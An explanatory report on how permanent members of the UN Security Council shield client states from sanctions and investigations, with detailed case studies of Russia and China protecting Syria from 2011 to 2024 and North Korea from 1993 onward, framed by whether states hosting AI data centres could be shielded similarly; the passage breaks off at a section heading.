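# How permanent members of the UN Security Council shield client states from enforcement, and whether states that host AI would be shielded too

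## How the Security Council enforces its decisions and how one member can stop it

The United Nations Charter gives the Security Council, a body of fifteen states, primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five are permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has one vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Only the Council can order all 193 UN members to impose sanctions on a state, and any permanent member can stop such an order by voting against it, a power called the veto.

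A permanent member can use its veto to protect itself or another state. A patron is a permanent member that protects another state in the Council because of an alliance, arms supply, trade or another interest. A client state is one that relies on this protection. Shielding means using a position in the Council to prevent, weaken or disable enforcement against the client. Enforcement covers binding measures, chiefly sanctions, and the investigation and monitoring that support them. These terms describe only the states' relationship in the Council, and a patron may have little influence over what its client does.

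Governments reject these labels. A veto can protect a client and a legal principle at once, and outsiders can rarely tell which mattered more. In April 2026 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping lane that Iran had effectively blockaded. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, objected that the text would set a dangerous precedent for international law, according to Interfax's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The United Nations' press record, *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO*, covers the General Assembly debate nine days later, in which the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, accused the vetoing states of choosing to shield Iran, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said that Council resolutions must not license the use of force. An editorial by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, quotes Ambassador Bruce of the United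 States as charging that Russia and China want to "render Iran a beholden partner".

Artificial intelligence may give permanent members new client states. No international AI agreement with enforcement powers exists. If governments concluded one and left its enforcement to the Council, a state that hosts large data centres for American or Chinese companies could seek the same protection from the United States or China. The Council's past record is the best evidence available of how far that state could rely on such protection.

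### Chapter VII and the vote

The Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII of the Charter, the treaty that founded the UN in 1945. The Council first determines, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as trade bans, arms embargoes and asset freezes, or authorise military action under Article 42. UN members must carry out these decisions. Under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Council mostly makes recommendations.

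For a procedural matter, such as adopting the agenda of a meeting, any nine of the fifteen votes are enough. Every other decision needs nine votes that include, in the wording of Article 27(3), "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this requires all five permanent members to vote in favour. From its early years, however, the Council has not counted an abstention as a veto, and the International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971, so a permanent member has to vote against a draft to veto it. Pérez Gil (2026) points out in *The basis of the veto power in the UN Security Council* that deciding whether a matter is procedural or substantive is itself a substantive decision, so permanent members can veto that as well.

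A patron can abstain to let a measure against its client pass without endorsing it, often in return for softer wording.

A draft can also fail without a veto if it gets fewer than nine votes. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed an American draft that supported Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara, which Morocco annexed in 1975, and would have ended the UN peacekeeping mission there. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, then received three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions. As Lederer (2026) noted in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, the United States did not need to use its veto. Because neither draft was adopted, the mission's mandate expired the next day. Any seven members can block a draft by withholding their votes, so a permanent member that gets six others to join it can do so without appearing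 in the veto statistics.

### Why the founders wanted a veto

The UN's founders had seen its predecessor, the League of Nations, fail. Every member of the League's Council could block action, and the United States never joined. The major powers preferred a veto for a few states to a veto for all, and hoped it would give each of them a stake in the new organisation, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the New York non-profit Security Council Report. Governments also accepted that a great power should be able to block enforcement measures that might require its own forces.

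The American, British and Soviet leaders settled the voting formula at Yalta in February 1945. According to minutes quoted by Pérez Gil, Stalin said he would never accept smaller states judging any act of the three great powers. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, thought the arrangement unreasonable and expected the British public to dislike it, but Churchill disagreed entirely. At the San Francisco conference that spring, where the founding states negotiated the Charter, small and medium-sized states protested that the veto violated the equality of sovereign states. They fought hardest against extending it to the peaceful settlement of disputes. Senator Tom Connally of the American delegation tore up his copy of the draft after telling them that they could go home and report the defeat of the veto, but would have to add that they had torn up the Charter.

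Pérez Gil defends the veto, arguing that it has kept the permanent members from war with one another for eighty-one years and that proposals to abolish it ignore how power is distributed. But nuclear weapons arrived in the same year as the Charter, and he credits them too with preventing great-power war. Since both were present throughout, their effects cannot be separated using this period alone. His argument is also much more persuasive for vetoes that stop the Council from acting against a permanent member, or from sending troops against a state for which a permanent member would fight, than for some others. It is hard to see a great power going to war over a one-year extension for a group of investigators. Security Council Report grants that the veto works as a safety valve, but holds that cavalier use of it has hampered the Council in several major crises and led to enormous suffering.

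The veto is secure because any amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent ones. Efforts at voluntary restraint have also had little success. About 130 states support a code of conduct against voting against credible action on genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but the only permanent members among them are France and the United Kingdom, neither of which has cast a veto since December 1989.

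### The duty to abstain

Article 27(3) also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI and under Article 52(3), which concerns settlement through regional bodies. The duty does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, including sanctions, so a permanent member may vote on sanctions against itself or its client.

Even under Chapter VI, the duty to abstain would seldom apply to a patron, because a state that arms or trades with one side of a dispute is not normally a party to it. Lawyers also disagree about when a matter is a "dispute" rather than merely a "situation", and Council members sometimes deliberately leave unclear which chapter a resolution falls under.

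States have in any case become less likely to follow the rule in Article 27(3) that a party to a dispute must abstain from voting. Security Council Report, citing a count by the legal scholar Enrico Milano, lists eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951 and sixteen breaches between 1952 and 1990. Argentina did follow the rule in 1960, when the Council considered the transfer of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina to Israel. Russia, however, used its veto when the Council considered Crimea in 2014 and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. None of the other permanent members invoked the rule in 2014, possibly because they did not want their own votes questioned later. The Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, calls for adherence to Article 27(3). For the rule to work, though, someone would have to define a "party to a dispute", and the permanent members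 have little reason to help.

### How a patron shields a client

A patron can try to block action before anyone drafts a resolution by arguing that the matter does not belong on the Council's agenda. This method is weak because decisions about the agenda are procedural and cannot be vetoed. Russia tried it over Iran on 17 September 2026, arguing that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue eleven months earlier and had no legal basis for the meeting. The meeting went ahead, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), and Russia and China had to use their vetoes instead.

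Much more shielding happens between the first draft and the vote. A hidden veto, or pocket veto, is a veto threat, spoken or expected, that keeps a draft from a vote or weakens it beforehand. Sponsors who expect defeat often never table their draft. Security Council Report's *The Veto* explains that historians have trouble with these cases because a paper trail exists only if a sponsor circulates the draft as a Council document, and sponsors mostly do that when they expect to succeed. The organisation's later study lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where such threats prevented meaningful action.

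When a draft survives the threat of a veto, the threat can still weaken its wording. Bahrain drafted the Hormuz resolution of April 2026, and the Gulf states wanted it to authorise force to protect shipping. The text put to the vote no longer did so, according to AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). The sponsors had repeatedly weakened the draft in the hope that Russia and China would abstain, according to *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026). Both vetoed it anyway, against eleven votes in favour and two abstentions. Had they abstained, the Council would have adopted a much weaker resolution than the Gulf states wanted, and the effect of the threat would not have appeared in any list of vetoes.

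The open veto, a vote against the draft in the chamber, exposes the patron to more publicity than any other method, since the patron has to act publicly and usually explains its vote. Sponsors sometimes want that publicity, so they put a draft they know will be vetoed to the vote to show support for a cause and record each member's position.

If the Council does adopt sanctions, the patron has further chances to protect its client. A committee of all fifteen Council members oversees each set of sanctions and decides by consensus. It adds people and companies to the sanctions list, removes them, and grants exemptions. It makes many of these decisions in writing, with a proposal passing unless a member objects by a deadline. Any member, elected or permanent, can therefore block a listing, and no public vote records the objection.

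Members can also obstruct enforcement by blocking the appointment of sanctions committee chairs. The chairs manage listing requests and brief the Council, as Security Council Report's *May 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes, and members treat the chairs of all the committees as a single package to which everyone must agree. In 2026 China and Russia refused any package that included the Iran committee, which they do not recognise. That committee was restored in September 2025 through snapback, a rule that reinstates lifted sanctions and cannot be vetoed. By July 2026 their refusal had caused the longest period without chairs since 1979, when the Council began recording them in a presidential note, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Massoud (2026) reported in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that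 the deadlock was in its eighth month in August. In September the Iran committee still had no chair and remained largely paralysed, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

The damage extended to committees on countries other than Iran, which went without briefings from their experts between written reports. The Council's presidency, which passes to a different member each month, took over only the committees' urgent work, and some members thought that resuming normal work would reduce the pressure to settle. China, which held the presidency in May, preferred not to circulate the Iran committee's report, so Colombia circulated it in June.

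Committees learn of violations largely through panels of experts, small groups of independent investigators who trace shipments and payments, make site visits where possible, and report to the committee. The UN Secretariat proposes the experts, and committee members can object to the names, so a patron can delay a panel that has been formally established. The client can also refuse the investigators entry.

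A panel's mandate also expires, usually after a year, and a permanent member can veto the resolution needed to renew it. Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the Iran panel's mandate on 17 September 2026, again against eleven votes in favour with two abstentions. Lederer (2026), in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, reported that the sanctions themselves, including an asset freeze and a ban on arms deals, stayed in effect. A veto can keep sanctions without an end date in place, because they continue until the Council votes to lift them, but it ends a mandate that lapses unless the Council votes to renew it. A patron that let sanctions through years earlier, or could not stop their return, can therefore still use its veto to leave them without investigators.

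### What the veto totals count

From 1946 to the end of 2025, the permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments, according to Security Council Report's 2026 study. Between January and October 2026, they cast five more on three drafts. Russia and China both vetoed the drafts on the Strait of Hormuz and the Iran panel, and Russia alone vetoed the one on Western Sahara. That brings the total to 325 vetoes on 267 texts.

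| Permanent member | 1946–2025 | January–October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (before 1992 the Soviet Union) | 155 | 3 | 158 |
| United States | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| China (including one veto by the Republic of China) | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Not officially attributed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 320 | 5 | 325 |

Permanent members cast the two unattributed vetoes in closed meetings on choosing a Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996. The official communiqués did not identify the countries, but the Soviet Union later acknowledged the first veto and the United States the second.

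These totals are a poor measure of shielding. They include many vetoes that had nothing to do with clients, such as the 37 of the 96 Soviet vetoes of the Cold War that kept new members out of the UN. They also depend on the sponsors of resolutions, who can raise a rival's total by forcing votes they know they will lose. Russia complained of this in the General Assembly, saying that vetoes are often "the consequence of a tactical struggle in the Council".

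The larger error is an undercount. The totals omit every draft that its sponsors gave up, every clause that they cut to win an abstention, every draft that fell short of nine votes, and everything that members block in sanctions committees. A patron whose threats are fully credible might never have to vote against anything. Security Council Report has proposed that a research institute record each veto threat, including who made it, how, and against what text, though it expects governments to deny some of them. Statistical studies of which crises the Council acts on provide indirect evidence about what the totals miss.

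The People's Republic of China has cast eighteen vetoes since the start of 2007, all alongside Russia. On several other matters, China abstained while Russia vetoed alone. The United States cast its first veto only in 1970, but has since used the veto more than any other permanent member, most often on matters concerning Israel.

After a veto, the General Assembly must meet within ten working days to debate it, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Under a 1950 procedure called Uniting for Peace, it can also recommend collective measures by a two-thirds majority. It cannot make sanctions binding, because the Charter lets it only discuss and recommend on such matters and reserves compulsory enforcement for the Council. The Assembly's 1 October 2026 debate on the Iran panel was to produce a summary for the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh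 latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), and the veto stood.

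## Russia and China for Syria, 2011 to 2024

In June 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) referred Syria to the Security Council, reporting that it had broken its obligations. Russia and China had opposed the referral within the agency, and the Council took no action on it. Over the next twelve years Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on Syria's civil war, ten of them together with China. If governments ever asked an agency to inspect AI data centres, the Council could fail to act on its referrals too.

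### The reactor at Dair Alzour

The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, and its agreement with Syria required the government to declare any reactor it built. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The United States told the agency in April 2008 that the building had been a secret reactor. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and then refused to discuss the site seriously for three years.

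In *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the IAEA's board of governors found that Syria had broken its agreement by building a reactor without declaring it or supplying the design, and decided to report Syria to the Security Council. Of the board's 35 members, 17 voted for the resolution, six voted against, 11 abstained and one was absent, according to Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against it. No state has a veto on the board, so a simple majority could send the case to the Council over the objections of two permanent members.

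Opponents could exploit the weakness of the evidence, because the agency had concluded only that the building was "very likely" a reactor and had relied partly on American intelligence. Diplomats from abstaining states told Crail that this was too fragile a basis for a referral. Hibbs (2011), in *The IAEA and Syria*, reported that the agency's experts were virtually certain and that its lawyers had added the words "very likely". The agency had also never demanded a special inspection, a procedure for reaching sites that a state has not opened. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's inspections, thought one would have made the case clearer.

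Russia conceded that Syria might have done something wrong, but argued that a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. Some of the abstaining governments agreed. Hibbs noted that even supporters of the resolution had trouble accepting the American claim of a threat to peace, and he predicted that the Council would not act because Russia and China had voted no.

An IAEA official briefed the Council behind closed doors on 14 July. Britain's ambassador, Mark Lyall Grant, called the evidence devastating. China's envoy, Wang Min, asked whether the Council should discuss everything that had happened in the past, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. The Council took no action. No member put a draft resolution on the reactor to a vote, so the list of vetoes omits the most relevant case of shielding in the Syrian record.

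### Eighteen vetoes

Syria's uprising began in March 2011, and President Bashar al-Assad's forces fired on protesters. Russia sold his government arms and kept a naval facility on the Syrian coast. *Imagining justice for Syria* (Van Schaack, 2020) recounts that in April Russia blocked even a press statement by the Council. On 8 June, the day before the IAEA vote, four European states circulated a draft condemning the crackdown, but they withdrew it because Russia and China threatened to veto it. In August Russia accepted a presidential statement, which needs the agreement of all fifteen members and is not binding.

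The Europeans tried again that autumn. They removed an arms embargo and sanctions from their text, leaving a statement that the Council would consider its options, including non-military measures under Article 41, after 30 days. Russia and China vetoed the draft on 4 October 2011. It had received nine votes, the minimum needed for adoption, so with one fewer it would have failed without a veto.

Security Council Report counts 18 vetoed drafts on Syria since 2011. Grouping them by main purpose shows what Russia would not allow and where it was the only permanent member to vote against a draft because China did not join it.

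| Purpose | Date | Content of the draft | For–against–abstaining | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn | 4 Oct 2011 | Condemn the crackdown, warn of later measures | 9–2–4 | Veto |
| Condemn | 4 Feb 2012 | Demand an end to violence, back the Arab League's peace plan | 13–2–0 | Veto |
| Sanction | 19 July 2012 | Threaten sanctions if heavy weapons stayed in use | 11–2–2 | Veto |
| Sanction | 28 Feb 2017 | Impose sanctions over chemical attacks | 9–3–3 | Veto |
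| Refer to court | 22 May 2014 | Send Syria to the International Criminal Court | 13–2–0 | Veto |
| Investigate | 12 Apr 2017 | Demand cooperation with the inquiry into a sarin attack | 10–2–3 | Abstained |
| Investigate | 24 Oct 2017 | Renew the chemical weapons investigation | 11–2–2 | Abstained |
| Investigate | 16 Nov 2017 | Renew it, second attempt | 11–2–2 | Abstained |
| Investigate | 17 Nov 2017 | Renew it for 30 days | 12–2–1 | Abstained |
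| Investigate | 10 Apr 2018 | Create a new investigation | 12–2–1 | Abstained |
| Order a truce | 8 Oct 2016 | Halt the bombing of Aleppo | 11–2–2 | Abstained |
| Order a truce | 5 Dec 2016 | Pause the fighting in Aleppo | 11–3–1 | Veto |
| Order a truce | 19 Sept 2019 | Cease fire in Idlib province | 12–2–1 | Veto |
| Admit aid | 20 Dec 2019 | Renew aid crossings from Turkey and Iraq | 13–2–0 | Veto |
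| Admit aid | 7 July 2020 | Renew two Turkish crossings for a year | 13–2–0 | Veto |
| Admit aid | 10 July 2020 | Renew them for six months | 13–2–0 | Veto |
| Admit aid | 8 July 2022 | Renew one crossing for a year | 13–1–1 | Abstained |
| Admit aid | 11 July 2023 | Renew it for nine months | 13–1–1 | Abstained |

Only two of the 18 drafts dealt mainly with sanctions. The first, in July 2012, would have given the Syrian government ten days to withdraw troops and heavy weapons from towns, and imposed sanctions if it refused. It would also have extended the mission of 300 unarmed UN observers sent to monitor a ceasefire. Russia and China vetoed it, as the sponsors had known they would, and Pakistan and South Africa abstained. France's ambassador, Gérard Araud, said the sponsors had pressed ahead because they would not be accomplices to paralysis, according to the United Nations' *Security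 Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012). The next day the Council extended the mission without threatening sanctions. The mission closed on 19 August, after the Secretary-General reported that the observers could no longer work safely.

The second sanctions draft, in February 2017, named commanders, officials and organisations that its American, British and French sponsors linked to chemical attacks. It would also have banned the sale of helicopters to the Syrian government. Russia and China vetoed it, Bolivia also voted against it, and Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan abstained. President Vladimir Putin said sanctions would damage the peace talks then under way in Geneva.

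The proposed referral of Syria to the International Criminal Court in May 2014 mattered because Syria had never joined the court. Without Syria's consent, only the Council could give the court authority over crimes committed by all sides throughout the country. Every member except Russia and China voted in favour. Russia accused the Western powers of hypocrisy for not wanting the court to examine war crimes in Iraq, according to *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria* (2018). Even if that charge was fair, it did not justify leaving crimes in Syria without a court.

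By the time of the truce drafts, Russia was protecting itself as well as Syria. Its air force had been fighting for Assad since September 2015, and the draft of October 2016 would have stopped military flights over Aleppo. Russia proposed a rival text that urged a ceasefire but would not have stopped the flights.

China voted against every draft to condemn Syria, impose sanctions or refer the conflict to the International Criminal Court, but abstained on all five drafts on chemical weapons investigations. Syria was still protected, because Russia's veto alone was enough to block them. Abstaining let China avoid defending chemical attacks in public.

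The sponsors' tactics account for some of the 18 vetoes. Van Schaack, an international lawyer who later became the US ambassador for global criminal justice, writes that Western states rushed doomed drafts to a vote to expose Russia's complicity.

### What Russia let through

Russia accepted several Security Council measures that Assad cannot have welcomed. It drafted the April 2012 resolution that sent UN observers to Syria. In February 2014 it voted for a resolution demanding that all parties, "in particular the Syrian authorities", let aid through. In December 2015 it supported resolution 2254, which called for a new constitution and UN-supervised elections within 18 months but did not require Assad to leave.

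The Council's most demanding resolution on Syria came after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. On 27 September the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which required Syria to let the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body that inspects chemical stockpiles, verify and destroy its arsenal. If Syria failed to comply, or if anyone in the country used chemical weapons, the Council was to impose measures under Chapter VII.

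Syria's declared chemical weapons stock, about 1,300 tonnes, had left the country by June 2014. Few other Council measures on Syria achieved such a concrete result, and the American threat of force probably explains much of this success. Russia had a strong reason to cooperate because disarmament spared its client a bombing campaign.

However, the Council needed another vote to impose the promised Chapter VII measures. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, stressed when the resolution passed that it allowed no automatic coercion. The February 2017 draft would have imposed such measures, but Russia vetoed it. A patron can therefore vote to threaten its client at little risk if carrying out the threat requires a second decision, which it can veto.

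A patron can later take back something it has allowed, as Russia did with the aid crossings into Syria. In July 2014 the Council unanimously authorised UN convoys to enter from Turkey, Iraq and Jordan without the Syrian government's consent. Russia stressed that this text, too, contained no automatic enforcement. But the authorisation had to be renewed, and from December 2019 Russia used its veto to bargain over each renewal. The Council cut the four crossings to two in January 2020 and to one that July. The last authorisation expired in July 2023, after which Assad's government gave the UN permission to keep using the crossing.

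### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

After 2013 the OPCW continued to find evidence of chemical attacks, mostly with chlorine, but its fact-finding mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. On 7 August 2015 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2235, which created the Joint Investigative Mechanism. This team from the UN and the OPCW had a one-year mandate to identify the people, groups or governments behind the attacks.

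Russia voted to create the Mechanism even though its investigators might blame Russia's client. It said that it wanted the culprits found. It had blamed rebels for the Ghouta attack, and Islamic State, the jihadist group that then held much of eastern Syria, was a plausible suspect in other attacks. The Mechanism could name those responsible but could not punish them, and Russia could end it by refusing to renew it. These reasons are inferred from the terms of the mandate and Russia's conduct, but together they suggest that the vote carried little risk for Russia.

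In 2016 the Mechanism attributed three chlorine attacks to Syrian government forces and a mustard gas attack to Islamic State. Russia disputed the findings against the government but did not end the investigation over them. In November 2016 it voted to renew the Mechanism's mandate for another year.

The findings became a bigger problem for Russia in 2017. In February the Western powers based their draft sanctions resolution on them. On 4 April sarin killed dozens of people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired cruise missiles at the air base from which it said the attack had come. Russia maintained that Syrian aircraft had hit a rebel chemical store, so the Mechanism was now about to judge Russia's own explanation.

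Russia vetoed the renewal of the Mechanism's mandate on 24 October 2017, two days before the Mechanism was due to report. It argued that members should read the report before deciding. Van Schaack recorded that Russia's representative also complained that the early vote was meant to embarrass Russia. In its report, the Mechanism held the Syrian government responsible for Khan Shaykhun. Russia then objected, correctly, that the investigators had not visited the town and had used samples collected by others. But the Mechanism had also compared the sarin's chemical traces with material from Syria's declared stockpile and found that they matched, which was hard to reconcile with the sarin having come from a rebel store.

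On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft to renew the Mechanism's mandate. Russia's own draft, which would have reopened the Khan Shaykhun findings, won only four votes. Japan proposed a 30-day extension to allow more negotiation, and Russia vetoed it on 17 November. Bolivia voted with Russia each time. The mandate expired that day, but the findings the Mechanism had already made stayed on the record. In 2024 Russia ended the mandate of the investigators of North Korean sanctions violations in the same way.

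Russia's veto of the Japanese draft suggests that by then it preferred to have no investigators. The draft's short extension would have given the Council time to negotiate better methods, if that was what Russia mainly wanted.

### The Libya argument

Russia explained its early vetoes mainly by pointing to Libya. In March 2011 it had abstained on resolution 1973, which authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians from Muammar Qadhafi's forces. NATO's air campaign under that resolution helped rebels overthrow him. In October 2011 Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that in Libya a demand for a ceasefire had turned into a civil war, and an arms embargo into a naval blockade. He added that Russia was not an advocate of the Assad regime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria’s Crackdown* (2011).

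The worry about another Libya was probably genuine at that point. South Africa, which had voted for the Libyan intervention, also said that states had abused Council resolutions. It suspected a hidden plan for regime change and complained that the sponsors had refused to rule out military intervention in writing. Hibbs thought Libya also explained Russia's vote on the reactor in June, months before Russia had a veto to justify. The sponsors replied that they had cited Article 41, which covers only measures short of force. Susan Rice, the American ambassador, called the Libya argument a ruse by states that would rather sell arms to Assad. The sponsors were right about the law, but a government that had watched the Libyan campaign could reasonably fear that a first resolution would make a second one easier to obtain.

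By February 2012 this defence was much weaker. The new draft rested on Chapter VI, which gives no authority for force, and mainly backed an Arab League plan for political talks. India and South Africa, which had abstained in October, voted for it. In July, Pakistan and South Africa abstained on a draft that threatened sanctions, so some unease about coercion remained, but India supported that draft too.

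The Libya argument cannot explain most of the later vetoes, because renewing an investigation or allowing a food convoy gives no state permission to bomb. Russia had also accepted aid convoys without Syria's consent in 2014, so it did not object to all outside interference. Van Schaack accepts that the argument may have been partly sincere at first but finds that it became increasingly tactical. The voting record supports her, since Russia kept vetoing measures that had less and less to do with military intervention as its own stake in Assad's survival grew.

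China justified its vetoes by citing non-interference in other states' internal affairs, and said that sanctions would make the conflict worse. Those arguments fit its votes against the sanctions drafts and the court referral better than its vetoes of aid. China usually follows the regional organisation concerned, but in February 2012 it voted against the Arab League's plan. Van Schaack cites the political scientist Minxin Pei's explanation that China had few interests in Syria and wanted Russian help in blocking action on countries where it had more. Such a bargain would explain why China voted with Russia so often, though the votes alone cannot prove that there was one.

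### Investigations that Russia could not veto

Other bodies did part of the work that Russia had blocked. In August 2011 the UN Human Rights Council appointed a Commission of Inquiry, which documented crimes by the government and its opponents without access to most of the country. In December 2016 the General Assembly created an office to collect evidence and prepare files for prosecutors. German prosecutors could act without the Security Council, and in January 2022 a court in Koblenz sentenced a former Syrian intelligence colonel, Anwar Raslan, to life in prison for crimes against humanity.

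On chemical weapons, the OPCW provided the replacement. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let it identify attackers itself. Its new team later found the Syrian air force responsible for attacks at Ltamenah in March 2017, Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma in April 2018. The Douma attack had prompted the draft resolution that Russia vetoed on 10 April 2018. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights.

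Russia's veto thus delayed the identification of attackers by a few years. It was more effective at blocking punishment, because none of these bodies could order every UN member to freeze assets or stop arms sales. American and European sanctions did serious economic damage, but Russia did not have to apply them and could keep supplying weapons.

### After Assad

Russia protected Assad's government in the Council until rebels took Damascus on 8 December 2024 and Assad fled to Moscow. That protection had kept his government free of UN sanctions for thirteen years.

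There were therefore no UN sanctions on Assad's government to lift. But his successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, was on the Council's terrorism sanctions list because he had led al-Qaida's Syrian branch. The Council removed him from the list in November 2025 by 14 votes to none, with China abstaining. The United States ended its main sanctions programme on Syria in June 2025, and Congress repealed the harshest remaining sanctions law that December. The European Union lifted its economic sanctions in May 2025 but kept measures against Assad's associates. A year later it fully restored its cooperation agreement with Syria, partly suspended since 2011, according to its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026).

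The new government also let inspectors in. It is working with the OPCW to dispose of the chemical weapons that Assad kept, according to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026). Syria's declaration under resolution 2118 had evidently been incomplete.

Assad allowed nuclear inspectors to take limited samples in 2024. Particles from one of three places connected with Dair Alzour pointed to uranium processing, according to Arms Control Today (2025). Al-Sharaa granted unrestricted access in June 2025. In July 2026 his government told the IAEA about a hidden store, and inspectors who visited in August had to break through walls to reach it. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Some 55 tonnes were in fuel rods, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret* (2026). The agency also confirmed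 that Syria had run a plant to make the fuel. ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor's design very efficient for producing weapons material.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board declared that Syria was no longer in breach. No state objected, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*. In *Syria*, Farrey (2026) told the board that Britain still wanted to know where the material had come from.

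These discoveries undercut the argument that Russia and China made in 2011. They were right that the reactor was gone, but its fuel remained outside international supervision through thirteen years of civil war. The danger was limited because natural uranium metal cannot be used directly in a bomb and Syria had no other known reactor in which to turn it into plutonium. Heinonen had suggested in 2011 that the Council could give the agency wider powers to search. Such an order might not have uncovered the store, and Assad might have defied it, but Russia and China kept the Council from issuing one.

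## China and Russia for North Korea, 1993 to 2026

Unlike Assad's Syria, North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006. Its patrons, China and Russia, voted for ten rounds of sanctions through 2017, which together are among the harshest the Council has ever imposed. But both vetoed new sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia alone ended the mandate of the experts who investigated violations.

### The referrals of 1993 and 2003

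In 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It joined because the Soviet Union required membership in exchange for help with nuclear research, according to *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003). When IAEA inspectors began work, they found discrepancies in the government's declarations. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear complex. (It never demanded one in Syria.) North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

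The agency's board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April 1993. China and Libya voted against the referral, while India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained, as Whitaker reported in *Pressure on Pyongyang increases* (1993). In May, with China abstaining, the Council adopted resolution 825, which asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but threatened no penalty. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, after opening direct talks with the United States.

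The inspections stalled again in early 1994. The United States wanted a binding resolution threatening further action, probably economic sanctions, if North Korea did not cooperate within a month. China used its veto threat to press for a milder, non-binding statement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *At UN, China Stalls US Drive for Action Against North Korea*. On 31 March the Council issued such a statement, which even welcomed the progress of earlier talks, as the UN Security Council's meeting record shows.

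In June 1994 the United States prepared sanctions that would first have restricted cultural exchanges, UN technical aid and possibly arms, and only later affected China's oil exports to North Korea. American officials expected China to abstain, as it had just done when the International Atomic Energy Agency's board condemned North Korea, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US to Propose Phased Sanctions On North Korea*. The Council never voted on the plan. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang, and on 22 June President Clinton suspended the threat of sanctions, as the Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* recounts. In October North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. China had weakened the Council's response in March, but the United States itself decided to drop sanctions in June.

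That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. On 12 February the IAEA's board referred North Korea to the Council again, by 31 votes to none. This time China voted in favour, and Russia and Cuba abstained. Russia called the referral premature, and its deputy foreign minister, Alexander Losyukov, told the newspaper Izvestia that North Korea had no nuclear programme, according to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003).

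Despite its vote on the board, China joined Russia in objecting to the Council's involvement during weeks of consultations among the permanent members. In the Council, China could block the outcome. On 8 April it stalled a statement criticising North Korea. The Council met behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before the withdrawal took effect, and its president could tell reporters only that members were concerned. RFE/RL reported that Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's UN ambassador, said condemnations would not help and the United States and North Korea should talk directly.

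China and Russia were only part of the reason for this weak response. Du Preez and Potter point out that the United States did not press for action, that the war in Iraq had divided the Council, and that North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. But the Council could not agree even to call on North Korea to obey the inspection agreement, with no penalty attached. North Korea tested its first nuclear device three and a half years later.

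### Why the patrons voted for sanctions

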